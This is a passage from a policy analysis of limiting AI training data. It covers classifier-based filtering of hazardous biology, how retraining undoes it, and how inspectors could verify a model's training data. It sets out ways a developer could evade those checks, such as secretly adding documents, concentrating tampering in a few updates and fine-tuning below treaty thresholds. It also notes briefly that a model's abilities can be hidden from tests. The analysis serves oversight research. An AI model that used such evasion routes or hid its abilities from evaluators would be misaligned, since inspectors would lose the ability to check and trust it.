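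Inspectors would also need a definition of code. A Python file clearly counts, but it is less clear how to classify a programming tutorial that is mostly English, a spreadsheet formula, a mathematical proof written for a computer to check, or a record of an AI agent typing commands. If the rule counted only source files, developers could still teach a model to program through tutorials and worked explanations, but a rule that counted every document containing some code would cover much of the technical web.

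A limit on coding data may also target the wrong data. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that coding data is abundant, while data showing good research taste, the judgement to pick ideas worth pursuing, is much scarcer. Machine learning papers and notes on failed experiments may contain little code but probably teach more of this judgement. A rule could restrict those documents instead, disrupting ordinary programming far less. However, AI companies write many of the most useful ones internally, so an outside regulator would struggle to describe them in a rule.

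The ceiling on test scores could catch a model that learned to do AI research despite the limit on code. Scher expects evaluators to fine-tune the model as part of the test, which shows what it could do after a little more training. This is important because adding code later is cheap. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code takes about

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

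which is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would require approval. But since evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, a low score would be some evidence of safety and not proof.

### The precedent of nuclear secrecy

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats a category called Restricted Data as secret from the moment it is created, or "born secret". Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material, and on using that material for energy, unless the government has declassified it.

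The definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject, not the author, so on a plain reading it would cover a weapon design that a model wrote, even if the model used only public sources. The closest test came in 1979, when the US government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, based on unclassified material and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on whether the government can keep such private work secret.

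The doctrine would be difficult to apply to training data. The Act's penalties for disclosure depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, and a developer who generates a trillion tokens may not know that a few of them describe a weapon. Developers without security clearance also can't look up which details are secret, so they can't build an accurate filter. Officials would have to supply the filter or run it on the developer's data themselves.

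A law that extended this kind of secrecy to other subjects would face a constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication), which US courts rarely permit. They also think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers text from language models, because the models are a tool that people use. A restriction on training might be easier to defend than a secrecy law, because people could still publish and read the text.

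Scher also cites a milder precedent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of individual patent applications that affect national security. An official has to act in each case, so the law does not affect most inventions. But reviewing each document in a corpus of trillions of tokens would be impractical unless software did nearly all of the reviewing.

Nuclear secrecy began in wartime government laboratories, before there was much to publish. Virologists and programmers have shared their work openly for decades, so no law could now make their subjects secret from the start. The Biosecurity Data Levels use the useful part of the nuclear approach, which is to classify data before anyone can distribute it. But they cover a much narrower set of new data, and qualified scientists outside government can use it.

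### Existing rules in China and the United States

A Chinese national standard for generative AI training data took effect on 1 November 2025. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), companies that offer AI services to the public may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter all the data they keep. At least 96% of the data checked must be free of risky content when assessors inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 98% when they use software to inspect at least a tenth of the data.

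The list of unwanted content comes from a companion standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard's 29 relevant categories include subversion, terrorism, pornography, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and invasions of privacy, but not virology, chemistry or nuclear physics. Instructions for a weapon might count as promoting terrorism or as content that other laws prohibit. An ordinary research paper on a dangerous virus would probably pass. CSET's introduction to an earlier draft of the data standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, notes that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

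The tests would also be far too lenient for hazardous science. A 2% failure rate in a 15-trillion-token corpus would amount to about 300 billion tokens. That much offensive language may be tolerable, but even a few detailed documents on making a virus more dangerous could matter.

The data standard, GB/T 45652-2025, is recommended, not mandatory (the "T" marks recommended standards). Companies still have some reason to follow it, because the companion standard supports the registration of AI services that can influence public opinion. CSET says it is unclear how far China can enforce the companion standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

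The SAMR standard requires a company that collects output from an AI service for fine-tuning to record the provider, the version and the date. Inspectors would need this sort of record to enforce a different kind of restriction, a list of permitted generators.

China does name dangerous subjects in another document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, called on developers not to train on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). A Chinese standards committee adopted version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*). It keeps the exclusion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Daily reports that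 the exclusion is there because broad training datasets may include basic knowledge of these weapons, which terrorists could then get from a model.

The framework is guidance for developers and regulators. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The phrase "sensitive data" is also open to broad interpretation. A ban could cover only weapon designs, or it could extend to everything relevant to biological weapons, which would include much of microbiology.

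In the United States, the nearest equivalent for biological data is a rule meant to protect people's privacy. A developer who wants to train a model on individual people's genetic data from the NIH must first get approval from one of the agency's committees. The rule doesn't cover data on viruses, but it shows that a US agency can restrict a type of scientific data without closing it to research. Bloomfield and colleagues based both the method and the warning about delays on this rule.

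### Checking who gets the data

Vendors of sensitive datasets could also check their customers, as banks do. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that vendors report their customers' identities to the government, and suggest licences and background checks for the most dangerous data.

*Know your scientist* describes a similar system for people who use biological AI tools. A research institution vouches for each user, software screens what the tool produces, and the organisation hosting the tool watches for suspicious behaviour over time. Hosts could use their terms of service to start requiring an institution's support, without waiting for a law. Vouching and monitoring would also work for datasets.

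According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a provider could monitor a dataset for a sudden surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country or a large download a week before someone leaves a job. It could also plant decoys, such as a realistic record of a protein that could not fold, and investigate anyone who opened one. A hidden mark in each copy would let investigators trace a leak to a particular user, though marks that survive editing are still difficult to make.

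Identity checks make most sense when few organisations hold the data and it is expensive to produce. A laboratory that has spent months measuring viral mutations can find out who wants the results. A vendor that hires virologists to write training questions would notice an order for 10,000 questions. The checks would do very little to restrict access to code, which anyone can download from public websites, or to text that a developer generates in-house.

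Academic laboratories may have little incentive to run controlled-access services. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner, who serves on promotion committees, warns that universities reward scientists for releasing software and models openly but seldom for releasing them with controlled access. Hosting a controlled service also costs money for years. Turner was writing about AI tools, but a laboratory with a sensitive dataset would have much the same problem. The shared platform that Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund would help with the cost, but it would not earn scientists more credit toward promotion.

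## Does keeping a subject out of the data keep the capability out of the model?

Access controls are meant to keep hazardous data away from developers, but most developers already have some of it, scattered through trillions of tokens of web text, and have to find it before they can leave it out. Experiments on fairly small models suggest that removing a factual subject such as virology from the training data leaves a model much less capable in that subject and about as capable in everything else. But people who can retrain the model can undo much of the effect, and there is little public evidence on the largest models.

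### From keyword list to classifier

Judging hundreds of millions of documents carefully is expensive, so the pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* saves its classifier for suspicious ones. The researchers, mostly at the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to remove biology related to weapons. They worked in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on potentially hazardous biology. A simple text search then looked for these terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to raise suspicion and went straight into the training data.
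2. A classifier, which was a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the suspicious documents and gave each one a probability of being hazardous.
3. The researchers removed documents above a chosen probability. They filled the gap with documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see roughly as much science.

A low threshold in the last step catches nearly every hazardous document but also discards many harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when this classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The team that built the filter chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged, 8.4% of the main training data and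 9.4% of the data for the final training stage. In a milder version, they used the classifier for the final training stage and removed 5.0% of that data.

A classifier that does well in testing can still make a poor filter. Anthropic researchers compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried using it to check what the small model had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The classifiers had been tested on AI-written documents,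 which may have differed too much from real web pages. The team settled on the small classifier alone.

### Removing documents or single tokens

Hazardous information often appears in otherwise harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. They also give the example of an article on growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A document-level filter must keep or drop the whole article, but a token-level filter can keep it and stop the model from learning the flagged words.

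A token filter adds a switch, *m*, to the usual training loss:

loss = −Σ *m*(*t*) log *q*(*t*)

where *q*(*t*) is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *t*, and *m*(*t*) is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The model still reads the flagged words as context, but training no longer rewards it for predicting them. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces the flagged words, so the model never sees them.

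The classifier has to classify each word in context, since "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security. Rathi and Radford therefore built one that uses the text on both sides of a word. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, and did less damage to knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

### What the experiments found

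In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also compared filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes.

| Experiment | Largest model | Subject removed | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | No better than guessing on the harder of two tests | No loss observed |
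| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", size not published | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Close to guessing on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology with token filtering, none elsewhere |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with virology kept | Worse prediction of such text, increasingly so in larger models | Small loss at every size |

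*Deep Ignorance* has the most convincing result for biology, partly because the researchers addressed weaknesses in the standard test. A model can score 46% on that test's multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance there. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though a competing method applied after training lowered those scores further.

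Anthropic's result is weaker evidence because even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing. Filtering cut that margin by a third, to 5.8 points. A model that scored higher without filtering would have been a better test.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because small models know too little about weapons for a filter to make a visible difference. Their largest model, trained with the strict token filter, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Document filtering was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. These factors are large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that

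loss = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the training compute and *k* is a constant. A loss that is 50% higher then corresponds to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 times, less compute. So a factor of 7,000 doesn't mean that the model is 7,000 times safer. Its answers to patients' questions give a better idea of the damage. One began by explaining that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

A model trained without data on a subject might also fail to recognise questions about it that it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with the strict token filter learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing medical questions twice as often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

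Filtering seems to be weak against some kinds of knowledge as well as offensive text. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that removing a whole field of science can build a lasting safeguard into a model, while removing a niche scientific topic does not. Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*, which suggests why filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn them if those documents are missing. But a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or willing to help with a crime, and it may even need to have seen toxic text to recognise and avoid it.

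### Biological models

Developers of biological models have relied on exclusion more than on any other safeguard. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins from the data before training the version they released openly. They reported that this made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

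*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* offers a more thorough test. The researchers used the design of ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, to train models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. They scored the match as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

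Scaling up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation by 0.196 for viral proteins and 0.232 for other proteins. The filtered model's correlation rose by nearly the same amount for other proteins (0.231), but by only 0.071 for viral proteins, about a third of the unfiltered model's gain.

That average hides large differences between virus families. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and in the largest model this was the only family with a clear loss on the mutation test. Some other families showed almost none. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so its performance could fall furthest there. A regulator who saw only the average could easily conclude that the filter had covered every dangerous family.

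A narrow filter worked surprisingly well in a model with 650 million parameters. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, made the model noticeably worse at predicting viral sequences. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, had only 1.6 times as much effect. Removing some families and keeping others made the model worse mostly at the removed families. This is encouraging for schemes such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, because it suggests that a model can't easily make up for a missing family by training on the others.

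But further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance at every model size. This took little compute, although larger models needed more. In 2025 Black and colleagues had similarly found that Evo 2's hazardous abilities partly improved after further training on the excluded genomes. Most viral sequences are public, so anyone who wants to reverse the exclusion can find the data. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

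### Supplying the missing knowledge later

Filtering the training data controls what a model learns, but a user can still give the model a document containing the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, both with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

How much this matters depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps its model closed decides which databases the model can search, and it can monitor requests. *Deep Ignorance* describes this control as an advantage, because a company could connect a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous question, which would give monitoring software more to detect. Users of an open-weight model can connect it to any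 library and turn off any monitoring.

The team also points out that people who can find the right paper to give a model could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This argument is weaker if the model can explain the paper to a novice or combine it with 20 others.

### Retraining by whoever holds the weights

Retraining is mainly a problem for open-weight models. A company with a closed model has to worry about it only if it lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone steals the parameters.

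In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining on hazardous biology as the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a business might do to adapt a model to its own documents, quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

The researchers admit that the amount of retraining their models withstood is not very large in absolute terms. They think finding good data could be the bigger obstacle. The fairly harmless set of documents and test questions they used cost its makers over $200,000, and a dangerous set might take more money and rarer expertise. If so, filtering an open-weight model's training data protects best when the removed data is also hard to get elsewhere. Viral protein sequences are easy to get elsewhere, but unpublished laboratory measurements might not be.

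In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made the effect of filtering last longer. While training a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text, they also trained it to do worse on the removed subject, again medicine. Bringing it up to the level of a model trained on unfiltered text then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Other researchers let the model learn the hazardous subject but confine that knowledge to a set of parameters that the developer can delete. Roland and colleagues add small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject, and use the labels on the training data to decide which module learns from it. The developer could then delete the virology module from the public model but keep it in a version for vetted laboratories. A similar method by Shilov and colleagues reduced the efficiency of training on general knowledge by about 6%.

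Confining the knowledge requires the developer to train on the text that a filter would remove, and Glarou and Jaggi's method probably does too. A law that banned hazardous data from training would therefore rule out some of the more promising ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of released models. A better law would let developers use such data under supervision, provided that the released model lacks the knowledge. The regulator would then have to test the model as well as its data.

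### Related subjects and general abilities

A model can learn part of a missing subject from related subjects. Roland and colleagues showed this in a simple setting by removing certain topics from a collection of children's stories. A model that had never read a story about a deadline still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training, because the task mostly required knowing ordinary English and how stories usually go. In the protein experiments, the filtered model regained part of its lost skill with viruses by training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed.

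The extent to which language models can develop dangerous abilities from data that a filter has approved is unknown. Casper and colleagues list whether this can happen in practice as an open question. Kaunismaa and colleagues made a weaker model more hazardous by training it on harmless answers, which is one reason to think it can. This limit of filtering applies to both closed and open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on anyone tampering with the model or giving it a document.

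Filtering is least useful for abilities that don't belong to any one subject. A model learns to reason from mathematics, law, detective stories and much else, and a classifier couldn't remove all of that without making the model useless. Hacking is nearly as difficult to filter out. Roland and colleagues removed a collection of cybersecurity papers, but their test measured only how well the model predicted other papers of that kind. A model trained on enough ordinary code might still find a flaw in a program. Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether filtering can limit attacks on computer systems without also limiting defence.

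In all these experiments, an unchanged score on general tests counts as a success, but a government trying to hold back general capability would want lower scores.

### Do the results carry over to the largest models?

Training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. Researchers disagree about what to expect at larger scales.

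Filtering became more effective as models got larger in every experiment that compared sizes, which is a reason for optimism. The largest models compared had 1.8 billion parameters for medicine, 3 billion for viral proteins and 5 billion for the subjects that Roland and colleagues removed. Roland and colleagues suggest that this happens because a small model improves mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further progress on virology has to come from reading virology.

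Pessimists argue that filtering could work less well on larger models because they need fewer examples to learn something. Shilov and colleagues warn that even a small amount of hazardous text that gets past the filter could be enough to teach the model the capability, and cite evidence that a small number of malicious documents can change a large model's behaviour. Larger models also train on larger datasets, in which the same filter misses more documents. Rathi and Radford, whose results support the optimistic view, accept that the trend they found could reverse in sufficiently capable models.

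These positions can be reconciled, because the pessimists are worried about imperfect filters, while the trend Roland and colleagues found shows what a nearly perfect one can do. They took each hazardous subject from its own collection of documents, so they knew exactly what to remove. When they labelled only half of the data, the filtered model predicted the hazardous subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. The method with deletable modules reduced this to the level of an ordinary model 60% of the way through, because unlabelled virology still tended to collect in the virology module.

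Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, yet they still found that filtering became more effective as models got larger. But adding even slightly more errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing more text, but this reduced the model's general performance. Filtering will therefore probably keep working in larger models only if the filters also get better.

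Evidence from a much larger model is discouraging but hard to interpret. According to Casper and colleagues, a study of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters, found that filtering its training data was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used to do it. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the problem lies with data filtering in general or only with how OpenAI did it.

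Testing with deletable modules might take less compute than training a second large model without the filter, since a developer can train one model and examine it with and without the module for that subject.

Expert reviews of data filtering have so far been favourable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls work on pre-training data an effective way to limit knowledge about biological and cyber attacks. It cites *Deep Ignorance* in support, so its endorsement adds little independent evidence about larger models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but advises against relying on it alone.

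In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that curating training data can limit harmful capabilities. They also judge that current techniques for managing AI risks, taken together, are improving but insufficient. They favour several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

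## Can an inspector confirm what data a model was trained on?

Filtering helps only if the developer trains on the filtered data. A developer could show an inspector a clean dataset and then train on a different one, or on the clean one plus a few extra files. The inspector can't rule this out by examining the finished model, because nobody can recover a list of its training documents from its parameters. Testing the model's knowledge helps somewhat, but a developer can hide a model's abilities. The inspector therefore needs evidence that links the model to the dataset.

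### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined this problem and proposed a first solution. In a proof of training data, the developer keeps a record of the training run that would be very hard to fake if the model had been trained on different data. The record relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code.

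1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into one number, the seed.
2. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will read the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of its parameters at that moment.
4. The developer gives the inspector the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The inspector recalculates the seed and checks that the starting parameters and reading order follow from it.
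5. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the inspector tests whether the model remembers the documents it has supposedly just read, and whether its parameters changed by a normal amount.
6. The inspector repeats the training for any suspicious segments and a few random ones, and checks that the result is close to the developer's next checkpoint. It won't be identical, because small variations in the hardware make every run slightly different.

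The seed stops a developer from choosing starting parameters close to those of the finished model and inventing an innocent-looking training history that connects the two. Changing one character in one document changes the starting parameters and the entire order in which the model reads the data, so a false dataset no longer fits the checkpoints.

The memory test works because a model predicts text better when it has just read it:

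memory of *d* = average loss on unseen documents − loss on *d*

where *d* is a document and the loss is the error in predicting it. In the experiments, memory was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model read a document, and then faded. An inspector can test about 1% of the documents in each segment and see whether the peaks come at the right checkpoints.

### What it catches and what it misses

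Choi and colleagues tested several kinds of cheating on a 124-million-parameter model whose training they had divided into 18 segments. One method was to join the beginning of one run to the end of another, which hides whatever the second model learned before the join. The parameters changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier documents. A developer could smooth out the change by inserting averages of the checkpoints on either side, but these averages failed the memory test because training had not produced them. The memory test also detected false claims that the model had been trained on documents it had skipped.

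The most important way to cheat on a data restriction is to secretly add documents. The memory test can't detect this, because the inspector doesn't have the extra documents to test. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment of web text, the parameters changed more than usual, and repeating the segment without the code gave a clearly different result. But they admit that their checks would miss a modest addition to a few segments. A developer might also disguise an addition by skipping some declared documents, or by temporarily lowering the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the parameters).

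The memory tests use only about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Each repeated segment in an 18-segment run adds another 5.6%. If a developer tampered with one segment and left no visible jump, an inspector who repeated two segments at random would have an 11% chance of finding it. If the developer tampered with nine segments, the chance of finding at least one would be 76%.

The method also needs the whole dataset, or at least each large batch of it, to exist before the model trains on it, which rules out reinforcement learning. The inspector also needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead repeat a chosen segment itself, saving checkpoints closer together until each piece is small enough for the inspector to repeat. They present this as an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved it secure.

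### Recording every update

A newer method, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), deals with added data more directly. It was designed to help researchers trust each other's results without repeating expensive training runs. Software runs alongside the training and, for every update to the model, records a fingerprint of the data and fingerprints of the model before and after. Each record depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. The software also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change.

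This took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory for a model with 2 billion parameters. In tests, the approach caught added, removed and swapped data almost every time once the amount reached the level that earlier research on poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) suggests is enough to matter. Choi and colleagues' method often missed the additions. Because the software records each batch when the model uses it, the approach might also suit reinforcement learning, though the main tests covered pre-training.

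However, Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, and a real cheat would probably concentrate it in a few updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that none of ten altered updates is replayed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With batches the size of those in the 2023 experiments, ten updates hold about 5 million tokens, enough for several hundred scientific papers. Replaying 30% of updates would catch this tampering 97% of the time but take much more computation.

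A more serious problem for a treaty is that the recording software runs on the developer's own machines. The fast version relies on a scrambled program that the developer supposedly can't modify or imitate. That may be good enough for the research leaderboard that Liu and Sharma built, but it would be a poor basis for trust between states whose intelligence agencies routinely break into software.

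### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

In principle, a mathematical proof could replace this trust. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a developer correctly trained a particular model on a particular dataset, while revealing nothing else about either. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the developer to that dataset without disclosing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which auditors can later query the committed data and receive answers with a proof that they are correct. An inspector might ask how many documents contain certain technical terms without seeing any of the documents.

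The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a single example, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts this at about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a three-month training run would take about 250 years to prove on the same hardware. The *VeriLoRA* timings are also for LoRA, which does not train all the parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties its proofs to a policy on permitted data, reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but on two to four large chips.

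*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a finished model reaches a claimed score on text that an auditor chooses. This avoids most of the computation needed to prove how the model was trained. Xia and colleagues put the main part of the proof at 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training took. The proof is useful for certifying performance, but it doesn't show which documents the model was trained on.

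Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The measured overhead suggests that an inspector could use zero-knowledge proofs for short fine-tuning runs well before they become practical for pre-training.

Secure hardware is much faster. Some AI chips can already create a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that runs only approved code and keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that two countries could use this to run a check without either seeing the other's secrets. They warn that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Both countries also have to trust the company that made the chip, which is difficult if that company is American and the country under inspection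 is China.

### Approval before training

Inspectors have an easier job if they are present from the start of a training run than if they have to reconstruct it afterwards. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, a run above 10²² FLOP could not start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the code against the list of permitted techniques. The treaty's technical body could reject a run if it didn't get enough access to the data. Once training began, the body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

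The treaty also provides for cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the chips have to be switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four include cryptographic proof of training and three include repeating declared work, but only two include both. Of these two methods, the draft treaty includes only repeat runs. It could easily be improved by having inspectors record a hash of the approved dataset before training starts, so that they could later check the run against it.

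If one country suspects another, it can request a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. These inspections suit chips better than data, because a country could delete files before inspectors arrive but could not empty a data centre in that time. Scher and colleagues also require the agreement's governing council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites.

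The main gap for hazardous knowledge is that smaller runs need no report. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an approved model with 50 billion parameters on 10,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each. That takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is 0.3% of the reporting threshold and about half an hour's work for 16 H100s. The treaty's authors want to prevent superintelligence, so this isn't an oversight, but their inspection rules would do little to keep a specific subject out of models.

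### Checking 90% of the data or all of it

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence agencies

Any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, and several together would compensate for each other's failures. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but inspectors couldn't rely on the three technical layers until researchers had solved a long list of problems. Until then, a determined state could probably get around those layers.

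Engineers have started working on some of these problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the traffic in and out of a group of chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which inspectors would check random samples of such records on computers with no outside connection.

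Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. The scheme is meant to account for all of that computing, so that none is left over for a large secret project. They note that it should work for checking a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about 100% of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing.

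For a limit on general capability, checking 90% of the training data may be enough. Suppose inspectors confirm that AI-generated text makes up 5% of the data they can check. The AI-generated share of the whole corpus is then between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on what is in the other 10%. The inspectors can't be certain whether the developer has kept to a 10% cap, but they can rule out a share close to the 45% in K2-Horizon.

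Confirming 90% of the training data is not nearly enough to rule out hazardous knowledge. The remaining tenth of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 1.5 trillion tokens, enough to hold those 10,000 virology papers 15,000 times over. Training on the papers once would add less than a thousandth of one percent to the run's computation, far too little to show up on a power meter. One or two people could do it, so there may be no whistleblower. The papers might have little effect if mixed thinly into pre-training, but the developer can save them for a short final stage, like the brief retraining that undid the filtering of the protein models.

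### How many documents to read

Even when inspectors have the real dataset, they can't read it all. They can take a random sample instead. If a share *p* of the documents is restricted, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 0.1% of documents are restricted, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. More generally, if a fraction *p* of documents is restricted, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/*p* documents. The table applies this to a corpus of 15 billion documents.

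| Restricted share | Restricted documents in the corpus | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 15 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.5 million | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 15,000 | 3 million |

A few inspectors could read 3,000 documents in a couple of weeks, which would be a good check on a developer who ignored a restriction altogether. But if they found nothing, they could conclude only that the restricted share was probably below 0.1%, which could still be millions of documents. To check as reliably for a set of 10,000 hazardous papers, they would need a sample of 4.5 million documents.

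Inspectors can do better by sampling each source separately. If the papers all came from an archive of a million documents, they would make up 1% of it, and a sample of 300 documents would be enough. But a developer who expected this could scatter the papers across many sources.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every restricted document they read. An inspector who recognises only half of them has a 78% chance of finding one among the 3,000, rather than 95%.

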